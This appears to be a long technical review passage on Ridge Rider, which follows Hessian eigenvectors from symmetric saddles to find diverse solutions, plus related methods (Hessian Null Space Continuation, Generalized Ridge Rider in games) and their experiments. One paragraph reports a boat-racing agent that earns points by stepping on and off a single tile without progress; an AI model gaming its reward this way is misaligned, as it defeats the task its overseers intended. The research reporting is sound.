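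The Hessian changes along the way, so the exact version of the algorithm recomputes the eigenvectors after every step. It then follows the one with the largest dot product with the previous direction. If that direction was (1, 0) and the new eigenvectors are (0.98, 0.20) and (−0.20, 0.98), the dot products are 0.98 and −0.20, so the algorithm continues along (0.98, 0.20).

A search that always followed the eigenvector with the most negative eigenvalue would not stay on the x ridge. At x = 0.55 on the x axis, just over halfway to the minimum, the curvature is −0.37 along x and −0.40 along y, so the search would turn in the y direction.

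The ride along y is more delicate. On the y axis, the curvatures are:

- −1 + 3y²/4 along the ridge, which turns positive near y = 1.15;
- −4 + 2y² sideways, which stays negative until about y = 1.41.

Until y reaches 1.41, the loss decreases on both sides of the axis, so noise that pushes the parameters off the axis can make the search leave the ridge. How easily this happens depends on the update method. Between y = 0.01 and y = 1.15, gradient descent with very small steps multiplies a tiny sideways error by about 80 million. Ridge Rider multiplies it by only about 3.7, because its steps follow the eigenvector, which tilts only slightly when x is small.

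A search might also follow the ridge for a while and then switch to ordinary descent. The next table shows the largest sideways error at the switch that still lets the search reach (0, 2).

| y at the switch | Largest sideways error |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.000000006 |
| 0.1 | 0.00006 |
| 0.5 | 0.034 |
| 1 | 0.38 |
| 1.15 | 0.58 |

An error of 0.01 would make the attempt fail at y = 0.1 but do no harm at y = 0.5. Riding the ridge matters most near the start, where descent is most sensitive to error.

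### The maximally invariant saddle

Reversing the sign of x or of y leaves the example's loss unchanged. These are symmetries, and the origin is the only point that both of them leave in place. Parker-Holder and colleagues call such a starting point the maximally invariant saddle. Among the parameter settings that every symmetry leaves unchanged, it is the one with the smallest gradient:

θ_MIS = argmin ‖∇J(θ)‖ subject to φ(θ) = θ for every symmetry φ

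A search that starts there has not yet made any arbitrary choices. In an invented game, two players each pull one of three levers and earn 1 if they choose the same one. They share a policy that has a score for each lever and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax. The levers are interchangeable, so the invariant policy pulls each a third of the time. The Hessian there has three eigenvalues: −2/9, −2/9 and 0. The zero eigenvalue corresponds to raising all three scores equally, which leaves the policy unchanged. Every direction that keeps the sum of the scores constant has a curvature of −2/9, so the Hessian does not favor any lever.

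The ridges that share an eigenvalue therefore lead to equivalent conventions, and following one of them can be enough to find the strategy "settle on one lever". If the starting policy had slightly favoured lever 2, the eigenvalues would have differed, and the search could have treated these conventions as separate kinds of solution.

Parker-Holder and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose a loss with n parameters doesn't change when N groups of m parameters swap places, and the starting point doesn't change either. The Hessian then has at most

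n − m(N − 2)

distinct eigenvalues. For the levers this is 3 − 1 × (3 − 2) = 2. A network made up of 64 interchangeable units with ten weights each would have 640 eigenvalues, of which at most 20 could be distinct. Sign reversals have a different effect. In the two-parameter example they don't produce a repeated eigenvalue, but they do make the two ends of each ridge equivalent.

The user doesn't have to know the symmetries. When a policy has separate scores for every state, the search can minimise

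‖∇J‖ − λ_H × entropy

where the weight λ_H is positive and the entropy measures how random the policy is. Parker-Holder and colleagues prove that among policies with equally large gradients, the most random one respects every symmetry. If it treated two interchangeable states differently, copying the more random choice to the other state would raise the entropy without changing the size of the gradient.

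The resulting point may only be close to stationary. For a single choice among actions with rewards rᵢ, the gradient for the score of action i is pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄), where pᵢ is the action's probability and r̄ is the average reward. If the rewards are 1, 1 and 0, a uniformly random policy has gradients of 1/9, 1/9 and −2/9, so it is not stationary. *Ridge Rider* therefore describes starting "at or near" a saddle.

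### Symmetric saddles in neural networks

For neural networks, Parker-Holder and colleagues start with weights close to zero. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons*, calculated all the eigenvalues at a related saddle in a network whose two hidden units must learn to behave like two target units. From a small random start, both hidden units first turn towards the average of the targets, where they are nearly identical, and only later separate. The saddle is where the two hidden units coincide.

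With 100 inputs and two targets at right angles to each other, Li and colleagues' formulas give 200 eigenvalues, 99 of them negative. The most negative is −0.60, and in its direction the units separate towards their targets. The other 98 negative eigenvalues are all −0.30, and in their directions the units separate in ways unrelated to the targets. Li and colleagues expect the direction with the most negative eigenvalue to dominate the escape, as x does in the two-parameter example.

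Ridge Rider would need to explore only two kinds of ridge here instead of 99. But the second kind wouldn't lead to a second solution. Li and colleagues prove that every stationary point at which both units have nonzero weights is either a saddle or the correct solution, possibly with the units swapped. So the number of distinct negative eigenvalues isn't the number of solutions.

In deeper networks, starting near zero may provide no ridges. A simple example is a model that outputs the product of its weights and has a target output of 1. With two weights, the loss is ½(1 − ab)², and the Hessian at zero has eigenvalues of −1 and 1. With three, the loss is ½(1 − abc)², and every second derivative at zero is zero.

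*Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) reviews earlier results showing that this difference is general. With one hidden layer, every saddle has a direction of negative curvature, while deeper networks have saddles without one, such as the one at the origin. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) also notes that the Hessian at the origin need not have a negative eigenvalue. Ridge Rider would need a different symmetric starting point for such a network.

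### The search and its fingerprints

The full algorithm turns these rides into a tree search:

1. Find the maximally invariant saddle, either by calculation or by minimising the size of the gradient.
2. Compute the eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues, or only the most negative few. For each one, store the current parameters and the direction in an archive.
3. Take an entry from the archive. Taking the oldest first explores all the early branches before going deeper, while taking the newest first follows one branch to its end. The search can also start with the entry that has the lowest loss.
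4. Step along the ridge, update the eigenvector, and repeat until a stopping rule ends the ride.
5. Compute the eigenvectors at the new point and add any new ridges to the archive. If no negative curvature remains, use gradient descent to find the minimum.
6. Return to step 3 until the archive is empty.

The stopping rule can depend on whether the curvature is still negative, whether the loss is still falling, and how fast the eigenvector is turning. In their main reinforcement learning test, Parker-Holder and colleagues required an overlap of at least 0.95 between successive eigenvectors, which allows a turn of up to about 18 degrees. When a step didn't meet this requirement, they halved it and tried again. The ride ended when the step became too small or the policy stopped improving.

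Each solution has a fingerprint, the list of ranks of the eigenvectors that the search followed at its branching points. In the two-parameter example, both x minima have the fingerprint [1] and both y minima have [2], because the fingerprint records the rank of the eigenvector but not which way the search went along it.

The lever game shows why the search may have to branch again. Suppose a ride steadily lowers the score of lever 1 and raises the other two equally. It approaches a policy that pulls levers 2 and 3 half the time each, so the players match in only half of their games. This policy is almost another symmetric saddle. The curvature is −1/2 in the direction that favours one of the two levers over the other, so a second ride can settle on lever 2 or lever 3. The resulting solution has a fingerprint with two entries.

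A fingerprint may not identify a single solution when an eigenvalue is repeated. A program can then return any set of perpendicular directions with that curvature, so two runs can follow the same fingerprint and end with different levers. Separately trained agents can use fingerprints to coordinate when the eigenvalues are unique. *Lyapunov Exponents for Diversity in Differentiable Games* (2021) extends branching to games in which learners have different objectives and useful branch points need not be saddles.

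### Using Hessian-vector products

For the Atari networks with 1.69 million weights, the full Hessian would have almost three trillion entries. The approximate version of Ridge Rider never builds it. It needs only the product of the Hessian with a chosen vector v, and a program can calculate this by differentiating twice:

H v = ∇(∇L · v)

Multiplying a vector by H takes only a small multiple of the computation needed for an ordinary gradient. The power method finds an eigenvector by repeating this multiplication. In the two-parameter example, the starting vector (1, 1) becomes (−4, −1), then (16, 1), then (−64, −1). After five multiplications, the x part is 1,024 times as large as the y part, so the vector points almost exactly along the x axis. If the strongest curvature is positive, the program can first subtract a large enough constant from every eigenvalue, which makes the most negative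 one the largest in absolute value.

After a step along the ridge, the program doesn't search for the eigenvector from the beginning. It starts from the previous one and adjusts e and λ by gradient descent to reduce

‖H e/λ − e‖²

where e has length 1. This error is zero exactly when e is an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ. For a better first guess at the new eigenvalue, the program adds e · (H_new − H_old)e to the old one. In the two-parameter example, moving from x = 0.2 to x = 0.3 changes the curvature along x from −3.52 to −2.92. The guess is exactly right because the eigenvector hasn't turned. Parker-Holder and colleagues prove that the adjustment converges faster when the neighbouring eigenvalues are further away.

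The published procedure for this version also simplifies the search. At each branching point, it picks one ridge at random from the few with the most negative eigenvalues, and it keeps at most one entry in its archive. A single run therefore follows one path instead of exploring a tree. Listing many solutions would require many runs, each with a different fingerprint.

### What Theorem 1 guarantees

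A step along an eigenvector doesn't always reduce the loss, because the eigenvector can turn away from the downhill direction. Theorem 1 gives conditions under which the loss must fall. At the current point, the part of the gradient that lies along the followed eigenvector must be at least a fraction γ of the gradient's full length, where γ is between 0 and 1. The step must also satisfy

α ≤ Δγ² / (16β)

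where Δ is the gap between the followed eigenvalue and its nearest neighbour, and β limits how fast the Hessian can change. Two steps of Ridge Rider then reduce the loss by at least γα‖∇L‖.

With γ = 0.5 and β = 10, for example, a gap of 3 allows steps of up to 0.0047, while a gap of 0.03 allows only 0.000047. A repeated eigenvalue has a gap of zero, so the theorem allows no step. This is awkward because the method deliberately starts at a point whose symmetries produce repeated eigenvalues.

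For rides that start at a saddle, Parker-Holder and colleagues also give a simpler condition that doesn't involve the gap. Every step reduces the loss if the steps are small, the curvature stays negative, and the eigenvectors along the ride all have positive inner products with one another.

Reviewers on the NeurIPS page for *Ridge Rider* (2020) questioned the theorem's assumption about the gradient. One doubted that it holds in practice, because the gradient and the eigenvectors keep changing and a network may have millions of eigenvectors. The assumption is reasonable close to the saddle. In the two-parameter example, a copy that has moved to x = 0.1 has a slope of −0.396 along x and zero along y, so the gradient lies entirely along the ridge.

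It can fail when the search branches again. Suppose the ride along y stops as soon as the curvature along y turns positive, at y = 1.15. The gradient there points along y, but the only remaining direction of negative curvature is x, so the overlap between them is zero. If a copy followed this new ridge, its loss would first rise from −0.56 to about −0.54. Further along, the ridge would curve towards one of the x minima, which the search had already found, so the copy would have a new fingerprint without reaching a new solution. If the ride along y had stopped only when the loss stopped falling, it would have reached (0, 2).

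Even when the assumption holds, the theorem guarantees only a lower loss, not that different ridges lead to different minima. Another NeurIPS reviewer tried the method on random cubic functions of two variables and found that the paths sometimes diverged and sometimes converged. The NeurIPS meta-review praised the method's novelty but criticised the lack of mathematical analysis of diversity, the paper's main claim.

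### Strategies connected by flat ground

Ridge Rider also needs negative curvature, and there may be none between two strategies. In the maze, a policy that picks between routes A and C at random has the same return as one that always takes A. Changing the probabilities of the two routes therefore doesn't change the return, so the Hessian has no direction of negative curvature between them for Ridge Rider to follow.

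*Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (Huang, Ostrow and colleagues, 2026) introduces a newer method, HNC, that searches such flat regions, starting from a trained network instead of a saddle. HNC looks for directions in which the curvature is close to zero. It takes a small step in those directions, then a few steps of gradient descent to correct any drift in what the method is meant to preserve. When the correction no longer works well enough, HNC recomputes the flat directions. Like the approximate version of Ridge Rider, it uses Hessian-vector products.

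For reinforcement learning, Huang and colleagues pushed the policy's actions away from the original policy's while preserving an estimate of the return. In one task, a simulated fly had to find the source of an odour carried by the wind. The original policy surged upwind into the plume and swept from side to side when it lost the scent. The search found a policy that followed the plume's edge smoothly and swept less, with a comparable return.

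They also used a small boat-racing game in which the agent is supposed to go round a track. It earns 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile clockwise, so it can collect points by stepping on and off a single tile. The researchers first trained ten policies on actual progress round the track, and all ten followed the track. They then ran HNC from each while preserving the points from the tiles. Three of the ten searches ended with a policy that stepped on and off one tile and made no net progress.

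HNC explores only the region connected to its starting network. Huang and colleagues found a wider range of solutions when they alternated HNC with a more global search method.

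## What Ridge Rider found in its experiments, and at what cost

Parker-Holder and colleagues tested Ridge Rider on small decision trees, a coordination game with ten levers, and two tasks in which a network classifies images of digits. The case for the method depends on these experiments because no theorem guarantees that different ridges lead to different solutions.

### Random decision trees

In the first task, an agent starts at the top of a tree and turns left or right at each decision point until it reaches an ending, which pays either 10 or −1. The policy is a table with one adjustable number per decision point. One tree in the paper has six decision points and seven endings, three of which pay 10. Always reaching any one of those three gives the highest possible return, so the tree has three equally good strategies. Because the researchers knew each tree completely, they could calculate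 what share of its strategies a search had found, which is rarely possible with a robot.

Gradient descent tends to find the rewards near the top. A policy that turns at random reaches a given ending two decisions down in 1 of 4 episodes, and one six decisions down in 1 of 64. If both give a reward of 10, they contribute 2.5 and 0.16 to the expected return, so the early updates mostly pull the agent towards the nearer one. Pacchiano and colleagues add that reaching the deepest reward in their example requires avoiding several penalties on the way.

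The main test used 20 random trees at each of the depths 4, 6, 8 and 10. Ridge Rider calculated the return and the Hessian exactly, explored at most six ridges from each branching point, and was limited to 100,000 steps. Three baselines took as many steps as Ridge Rider had used on the same tree: gradient descent from random starting points, gradient descent from the saddle, and random directions from the saddle. Ridge Rider often found more than 90% of the rewarded endings, while gradient descent found at most 50% at any depth. Random directions also did poorly.

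Gradient descent from the saddle is a weak baseline because every run follows the same path. Random starting points make a fairer comparison, but Ridge Rider still needed more computation per step because it recalculated the Hessian's eigenvectors each time. It also adjusted its step size, while the baselines used a fixed size of 0.1. With the same fixed size, Ridge Rider found fewer endings but still beat all the baselines.

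An agent normally has to learn about its environment from experience, so the researchers also tried a version that estimated the return from 100 sampled episodes. It used Loaded DiCE, which writes the loss so that differentiating it twice gives a usable estimate of the Hessian. A second set of parameters learned to predict returns, to make the estimates less noisy. The tests used ten random trees per depth. At depths 4 and 6, this version clearly beat an ordinary method that also learned to predict returns, and it had an advantage on larger trees too. Parker-Holder and colleagues call these results only indicative because the task is so simple. Neither version trained a neural network to act, so the tests don't show whether Ridge Rider could find several gaits for a simulated robot.

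### Ten levers and an unknown partner

The coordination game works like the three-lever example, but with ten levers and unequal payoffs for matching. The original version, from *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), had nine levers that paid 1 and one that paid 0.9. Parker-Holder and colleagues made it harder by adding a tempting middle option:

| Levers | Payoff for matching | Expected payoff for two strangers who both choose from this group |
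|---|---|---|
| Seven | 1 | 0.14 |
| Two | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| One | 0.6 | 0.60 |

An agent that trains with its own partner learns to pull one of the seven best levers and earns 1 every time. Nothing in the game distinguishes these seven levers, so two separately trained agents match only one time in seven when they are paired. Agents that have not trained together do best by choosing the lever that pays 0.6, because it is the only one with that payoff.

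Ridge Rider lets two players find that lever without communicating, provided they agree on the procedure beforehand. Each player does the following alone:

1. Run the search several times from the maximally invariant saddle, and record the policy that each ridge leads to.
2. For each fingerprint, pair up the policies from different runs and calculate their average return.
3. Play a policy from the fingerprint with the highest average.

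The eigenvalues explain why this works. Suppose both players share a policy with one score per lever. The gradient is zero when each lever's probability is proportional to 1 divided by its payoff. This gives the 0.6 lever a probability of 15%, each 0.8 lever 11%, and each of the other seven 9%. Calculating the Hessian there gives these negative eigenvalues:

| Eigenvalue | What the direction mainly changes |
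|---|---|
| −0.0254 | The score of the 0.6 lever |
| −0.0200 | The score of one 0.8 lever relative to the other |
| −0.0189 | The scores of both 0.8 levers together |
| −0.0160, six times | The scores of the seven best levers relative to one another |

The most negative eigenvalue appears only once, so its direction ranks first in every run, and every run can follow it to the 0.6 lever. The six equal eigenvalues have no fixed order, so the same fingerprint can lead to different levers in different runs, as with three levers. This mismatch shows up in the cross-play average.

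The experiment repeated a 25-run procedure five times. The first ridge reliably led to the 0.6 lever and earned 0.6 in cross-play, the best that strangers can do. Two other ridges led to the 0.8 levers, and the remaining seven scattered over the levers that paid 1. Other-Play must be told in advance which levers are interchangeable, but Ridge Rider infers this from the curvature. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) lists the game among the settings where leading coordination methods fail completely. However, the game is a single choice among ten actions, with payoffs that both players know exactly. Noisy estimates could change the order of the eigenvalues, and then a shared fingerprint would no longer select the same lever.

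### Learning digits in a different order

Parker-Holder and colleagues tested the approximate version of Ridge Rider on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, using a small network with roughly 100,000 weights. The weights started close to zero and moved along ridges instead of down the gradient, and the network reached about 98% accuracy on both the training and the test images.

They then changed only the first ridge, keeping the initial weights and settings the same. The network learned to recognise 0 and 1 first when it started on the ridges with the most negative curvature, and 2 and 3 first when it started on those in the middle of the range. Ridges ranked below about 30th led to features for the digit 8.

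The choice of ridge therefore changed the course of learning. But a network that gets 98% of the images right must recognise all ten digits, whichever it learned first. An enumeration of solutions would need finished networks that classify the images differently, and the experiment doesn't test whether these did.

### Colour as a shortcut

Colored MNIST has two different solutions, one based on the digit's shape and the other on its colour. The task is to say whether a digit is below 5, but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a classifier that reads the digits perfectly scores 75%. The images are also red or green. Colour matches the label 80% and 90% of the time in the two training sets, but only 10% of the time in the test set. A classifier that looks only at colour would therefore score 85% in training and 10% in the test.

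For this task, the researchers split the network into a part that extracts features from the image and a part that predicts the label from them. They searched the second part for a direction with similar negative curvature in both training sets, and trained the first part to make such a direction exist. Colour predicts the label better in one training set than in the other, while the digit predicts it equally well in both, so requiring the curvatures to agree should favour using the digit.

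The table gives accuracy in percent. Invariant risk minimisation, an established method, penalises a network for relying on features that work differently in different training sets.

| Method | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4 | 17.8 |
| Ridge Rider | 65.5 | 58.4 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 69.7 | 65.7 |
| Best possible from the digit | 75 | 75 |

Ridge Rider avoided the colour shortcut, but it achieved only about a third of the possible improvement over guessing, which scores 50%. Invariant risk minimisation achieved almost two-thirds. The 95% confidence intervals of the two test scores don't overlap, though Parker-Holder and colleagues describe Ridge Rider's result as in line with methods that find the digit. Its score of 58.4%, averaged over 30 runs, is also a high point, reached after nine steps along the ridge. The method looked for one particular kind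 of solution, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether it can list several.

### Which parts of the method matter

The researchers also removed parts of the algorithm to see which were necessary. One version, "fixed eigenvectors", kept following the ridge's original direction instead of updating it. Another, "random descent directions", picked directions at random and reversed any that would have increased the loss.

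| Version | Trees of depth 12 | MNIST accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge Rider | Strong | About 98% |
| Fixed eigenvectors | Competitive with Ridge Rider | At most 90% |
| Random descent directions | Weaker | At most 30% |

On MNIST, none of the 2,000 trials of fixed eigenvectors with different settings beat a simple linear classifier, so an unlucky choice of settings is unlikely to explain the poor result.

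A likely reason for the difference is that the tree policies have a separate number for each decision point. Moving far enough in any fixed direction makes every choice nearly certain, and the sign of each entry in that direction determines whether the agent turns left or right. An eigenvector calculated at the saddle can therefore lead to a reward if it has the right signs for the decisions on the path there. In a neural network, the effect of one weight depends on the others, so the useful direction changes as the network learns. The success of fixed eigenvectors in the trees is therefore poor evidence that a larger policy could work without the updates, which take a lot of compute.

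### The reviewers' objections

One NeurIPS reviewer of Parker-Holder and colleagues' paper said the method needs an extremely large amount of computation. The exact algorithm finds all the eigenvectors after every step, which takes on the order of m³ operations for a network with m weights, or about 10¹⁵ for 100,000 weights. The reviewer also warned that the number of copies could grow as large as the number of weights.

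The approximate version avoids the full calculation, and symmetries can reduce the number of ridges worth exploring, but the method still takes a lot of computation. In the run that reached 98% on MNIST, the program adjusted the eigenvector 236 times after each step along the ridge, each time using Hessian-vector products. *Lyapunov Exponents for Diversity in Differentiable Games* repeated the MNIST test and found that Ridge Rider's method needed 100,000 of these products to reach 83% accuracy and a million to reach 91%, though a different way of estimating the eigenvectors needs somewhat fewer. Ordinary gradient descent easily fits the training images perfectly. Pacchiano and colleagues also acknowledge that the method needs many samples when the Hessian is noisy, as it usually is in reinforcement learning.

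Another objection was that different ridges may lead to the same solution, as sometimes happened when a reviewer tried random cubic functions. The tree experiments show that ridges can separate solutions well in small problems, since a search that finds over 90% of the endings must have followed ridges to many different solutions. The paper doesn't report how many ridges ended at a solution the search had already found. That number affects how much compute the method wastes, and a search that finds each solution a hundred times is hardly better than changing the seed. On MNIST, the only evidence of diversity is about the order of learning.

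The reviewer who tried the cubic functions suspected that any set of distinct descent directions might work as well as eigenvectors, and the meta-review of Parker-Holder and colleagues asked for a comparison with random descent directions at right angles to one another. The published paper includes random descent directions, which did badly in both tests. This only partly addresses the concern, because the random directions replaced the eigenvectors for the whole ride. An alternative that needs less computation would be to take one long step in each of several random directions and then switch to gradient descent. Starting gradient descent from random points is similar, and it found at most half the endings in the trees, but the paper has no such comparison for finding different solutions with a neural network.

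Random directions are more useful around large networks that have already learned a lot. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added random noise to the weights of pretrained language models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The noise improved task scores more often in larger models. The altered models were specialists, and one might improve at mathematics but get worse at chemistry. In a simpler test, noise had little effect on an untrained network. This fits Ridge Rider's results on MNIST, where the search starts near zero. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) repeated the search on grade-school mathematics with 18 models, testing 300 random changes at several noise levels and keeping the best 20. It found changes that still helped on new problems in 12 of the models, but on average only a fifth of the selected changes did.

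These results support the reviewer's suspicion when the goal is to find models that are good at different things, but they don't show that random noise finds different ways of doing the same task. Gan and Isola also attribute part of the improvement to better-formatted answers, which would hardly count as a new strategy.

### Later work on large networks

As of December 2026, no published work appears to have used Ridge Rider's branching search on a large language model or a large reinforcement learning policy. Curvature can now be measured at that scale. *HessFormer* (2025) calculates Hessian-vector products for a model with 70 billion parameters on one machine with several GPUs. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (Granziol and Juarev, 2026) estimates the distribution of Hessian eigenvalues for models with up to 100 billion parameters. Both measure the curvature at a given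 set of weights without following separate directions to new solutions.

Hessian Null Space Continuation, which searches along flat directions, is the method most similar to Ridge Rider that has been used on a larger network. Huang and colleagues applied it to an image classifier with 22 million weights. Changing the weights by only 1.3% kept accuracy within one percentage point of the original, but made the classifier's internal representations less similar to the original's than an untrained network's are. Each Hessian-vector product took about a second on one modern graphics processor, and each step took about a minute. At that speed, the million products that Ridge Rider needed to reach 91% on MNIST would take almost 12 days. Huang and colleagues suggest extending their method to language models but have not done so.

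Parker-Holder and colleagues wrote that a larger version of Ridge Rider would need ways to cope with noise, a way to find eigenvectors away from the extremes of the spectrum with less computation, and a more reliable way to follow eigenvectors. The power method finds the eigenvectors at the extremes most easily. Finding the thirtieth ridge, which might be necessary if the first 29 lead to familiar solutions, takes much more computation.

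## Branching when several learners have different objectives

Ridge Rider assumes that every parameter changes to reduce the same loss, which isn't true in many games. In the stag hunt, for example, each player has its own payoff and adjusts only its own policy, and one player's improvement can leave the other worse off. There may then be no single quantity that falls throughout training, and saddle points no longer mark every place where training can branch.

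### Why learning can go round in circles

In a minimal example, player A controls a number x and tries to minimise xy, while player B controls y and tries to minimise −xy. If both take gradient steps of size α at the same time, the updates are

x ← x − αy

y ← y + αx

With α = 0.1, each step rotates the point (x, y) about 5.7 degrees around the origin and moves it 0.5% further out. After 63 steps, the point has gone around once and is 37% further from the origin. The origin is the game's only solution, in the sense that neither player can do better by changing alone, but the players never reach it.

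The matrix of second derivatives shows why. *Lyapunov Exponents for Diversity in Differentiable Games*, which extends Ridge Rider to games, uses the "game Hessian", whose upper rows hold derivatives of A's gradient and whose lower rows hold derivatives of B's. Here the rows are (0, 1) and (−1, 0). With a single loss, the two off-diagonal entries would have to be equal, which makes every eigenvalue real. In this game they are 1 and −1, so the eigenvalues are i and −i, which are imaginary and correspond to rotation. The eigenvectors are also complex, so a program can't simply add one of them to the weights and follow it downhill.

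LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness) is one of the algorithms that can settle at such a solution. Each player accounts for how its own change will affect the other's next update. In the example, moving x further from zero leads B to shift y in the direction that is worse for A. Accounting for this adds a term proportional to x to A's gradient, and one proportional to y to B's. If the added terms are x and y themselves, each step multiplies the distance from the origin by about 0.91, so the players spiral inwards.

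### Boundaries without saddles

*Lyapunov Exponents for Diversity in Differentiable Games* uses "bifurcation" for a region of parameter space where a small change in the starting point leads to a very different training path. In mathematics, the word more often means a change in a system's behaviour as one of its settings varies. With a single loss, the relevant bifurcations are at saddles, which a search can find by looking for points where the gradient is zero.

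In a game, the gradients may be far from zero at a boundary between outcomes. Suppose training spirals in to one solution from anywhere within a distance of 1 of it, and spirals away to another solution from anywhere further out. The boundary is a circle, and parameters that start exactly on it move around it forever. A search for a zero gradient may end at the centre of the circle, and training returns there after any small step away.

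The paper includes a two-parameter game with such a boundary. The game mixes a simplified prisoner's dilemma with matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. It has two solutions, one where both players cooperate and one where both choose at random. There is no saddle near the boundary between them, so Ridge Rider's usual starting point can't lead to both.

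### Measuring how fast training paths separate

The Lyapunov exponent measures how quickly neighbouring paths move apart. Let J be the matrix that describes how one training step stretches, shrinks or turns a small displacement of the parameters. For plain gradient steps, J = I − αĤ, where Ĥ is the game Hessian and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a displacement unchanged. The truncated exponent averages the stretching over k steps. In the form that Lorraine (2023), in *Scalable Nested Optimization for Deep Learning*, gives, it is

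λₖ(ω₀, d) = (1/k) Σⱼ₌₁ᵏ log ‖Jⱼ₋₁ d‖²

where ω₀ is the starting point, d is a displacement of length 1, and Jⱼ₋₁ is the matrix at the point the run has reached after j − 1 steps. A positive exponent means that paths separate, and a negative one means that they converge. The formula applies every matrix to the same d, although a real displacement would turn along the way.

A simple loss with two minima makes this concrete. Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2025), in *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks*, use

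L(w) = w⁴/4 − w²/2

which has minima at −1 and 1 and a boundary between them at 0. With a step size of 0.1, J is the single number 1.1 − 0.3w². Over ten steps, the exponent is 0.19 for a run that starts at 0, −0.08 for one that starts at 0.5, and −0.45 for one that starts at 1. A search that begins at 0.5 and increases the exponent therefore moves towards the boundary.

This works only if the number of steps is limited. Over infinitely many steps, runs starting at 0.5 and 0.9 both have an exponent of −0.45, because the time they spend close to the minimum dominates the average. The exponent is then constant on each side of the boundary, so the search has no gradient to follow.

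### Generalized Ridge Rider

Generalized Ridge Rider (GRR) uses the truncated exponent to decide where to branch:

1. Start somewhere and adjust the parameters by gradient ascent to increase the largest exponent, the one for the direction in which paths separate fastest.
2. Take the leading eigenvectors from that calculation and make two copies of the parameters for each, one moved forwards along it and one moved backwards.
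3. Train every copy with an ordinary optimiser, such as simultaneous gradient descent or LOLA.
4. If a copy stops at a point where J still has an eigenvalue larger than 1 in size, small displacements there can still grow, so branch again.
5. Keep the distinct solutions and rank them.

At a saddle of a single loss, the largest eigenvalue of J = I − αH corresponds to the direction of most negative curvature, so GRR and Ridge Rider choose the same direction first.

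A large exponent guarantees separation in only one direction. To branch in several perpendicular directions, the search can increase the sum of their exponents, but paths may then separate extremely fast in one direction while still converging in another. Increasing the smallest exponent instead avoids this.

The second step also requires choosing how far to move. Too short a move may not cross the boundary, and too long a one may skip interesting regions. The researchers tried a single step, and also many small steps, stopping when the direction no longer agreed with the players' gradients. Lorraine lists the right distance as an open problem, along with the number of steps in the exponent. With too few steps the search may miss a boundary, and with too many the exponent changes too sharply to optimise. The method also has no guarantees when training is noisy.

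### Cooperation and defection

The main test was the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. In a single round, a player always does better by defecting, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each player's loss is 1 if both always cooperate and 2 if both always defect. A policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The program calculated the expected losses exactly, so there was no sampling noise.

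The two players have ten parameters between them, which gives at most ten eigenvectors and 20 branches. The researchers therefore compared GRR with 20 random starts.

| Search | Lowest loss found | Highest loss found |
|---|---|---|
| GRR, then plain gradients | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| GRR, then LOLA | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| 20 random starts, plain gradients | 1.997 | 1.998 |
| 20 random starts, LOLA | 1.000 | 1.396 |
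| Branching from one untuned random start | 2.000 | 2.000 |

GRR found both mutual cooperation and mutual defection. With plain gradients, all 20 runs from random starting points ended in defection, although the first row shows that plain gradients can reach cooperation from a suitable starting point. Those 20 runs don't show that cooperation is very rare, because they are compatible with a chance of up to about 14% per run. In the last row, every branch reached the same solution, so the choice of starting point mattered as well as the branching.

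The exponent wasn't essential in this game, however. *Using Bifurcations for Diversity in Differentiable Games* describes an earlier version of the method that started from the most random saddle it could find, much as Ridge Rider does. That version's losses also ranged from 1 to 2. Stronger evidence for the exponent comes from the game that mixes in matching pennies, where GRR found both solutions by branching at the boundary and training with LOLA.

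The comparison also counts only two kinds of solution, cooperation and defection. After a round in which both players had defected, the policies from LOLA's random starts cooperated with probabilities between 0 and 95%, while GRR's policies never exceeded about 10%. The policies from random starts were more varied by this measure, though players who always cooperate never reach mutual defection.

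### Digits and generative networks

Using J, as GRR does, also reduces the computation Ridge Rider needs. If the step size is small enough, the power method can find the leading eigenvector of J without repeatedly re-estimating the most negative eigenvalue of H. The table compares the accuracy each method reached on MNIST after the same number of Hessian-vector products.

| Products | Using J | Ridge Rider's method |
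|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 19% | 11% |
| 100,000 | 89% | 83% |
| 1,000,000 | 93% | 91% |

The test measures only how efficiently the program follows eigenvectors. It doesn't compare the variety of the resulting classifiers.

A larger test used generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator makes artificial data and a discriminator is trained to distinguish it from real data. The two networks have opposing objectives, and the generator often learns to imitate only part of the real data, which in this test came from several separate clusters. The researchers measured the ten-step exponent at random initial weights, branched in the top five directions, and trained each of the five GANs for 10,000 updates. They then scored the five together by a log-probability, where numbers closer to zero are better. Each entry gives the average exponent, followed by the score.

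| Scale of initial weights | Step size 0.1 | Step size 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.85; −12,321 | 0.95; −16,342 |
| 0.1 | 6.57; −10,846 | 6.49; −13,691 |
| 10 | −0.01; −23,459 | 0.05; −46,659 |

At both step sizes, the scale with the largest exponent gave the best set of GANs. The best single GAN in the best set scored −12,861, so the set's members had probably learned different parts of the data. Measuring an exponent took fewer than 1,000 gradient evaluations, compared with about 50,000 for training a set, so it could be a way to choose initial weights with little compute. But the exponent didn't predict scores across step sizes, since an exponent of 0.85 in the left column had a better score than one of 6.49 in the right. The table also doesn't include five GANs trained from separate random starts, which might have been just as varied. The researchers measured exponents here but didn't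 optimise them, which Lorraine writes is difficult at this scale.

### A different optimiser has different branch points

J describes a training step, so it depends on the update rule as well as the losses. In the game that mixes in matching pennies, plain gradients led to cooperation from every starting point, while LOLA could reach either solution. High exponents also appeared in different places for the two algorithms. When LOLA's step size was too large, it circled the random solution instead of settling there.

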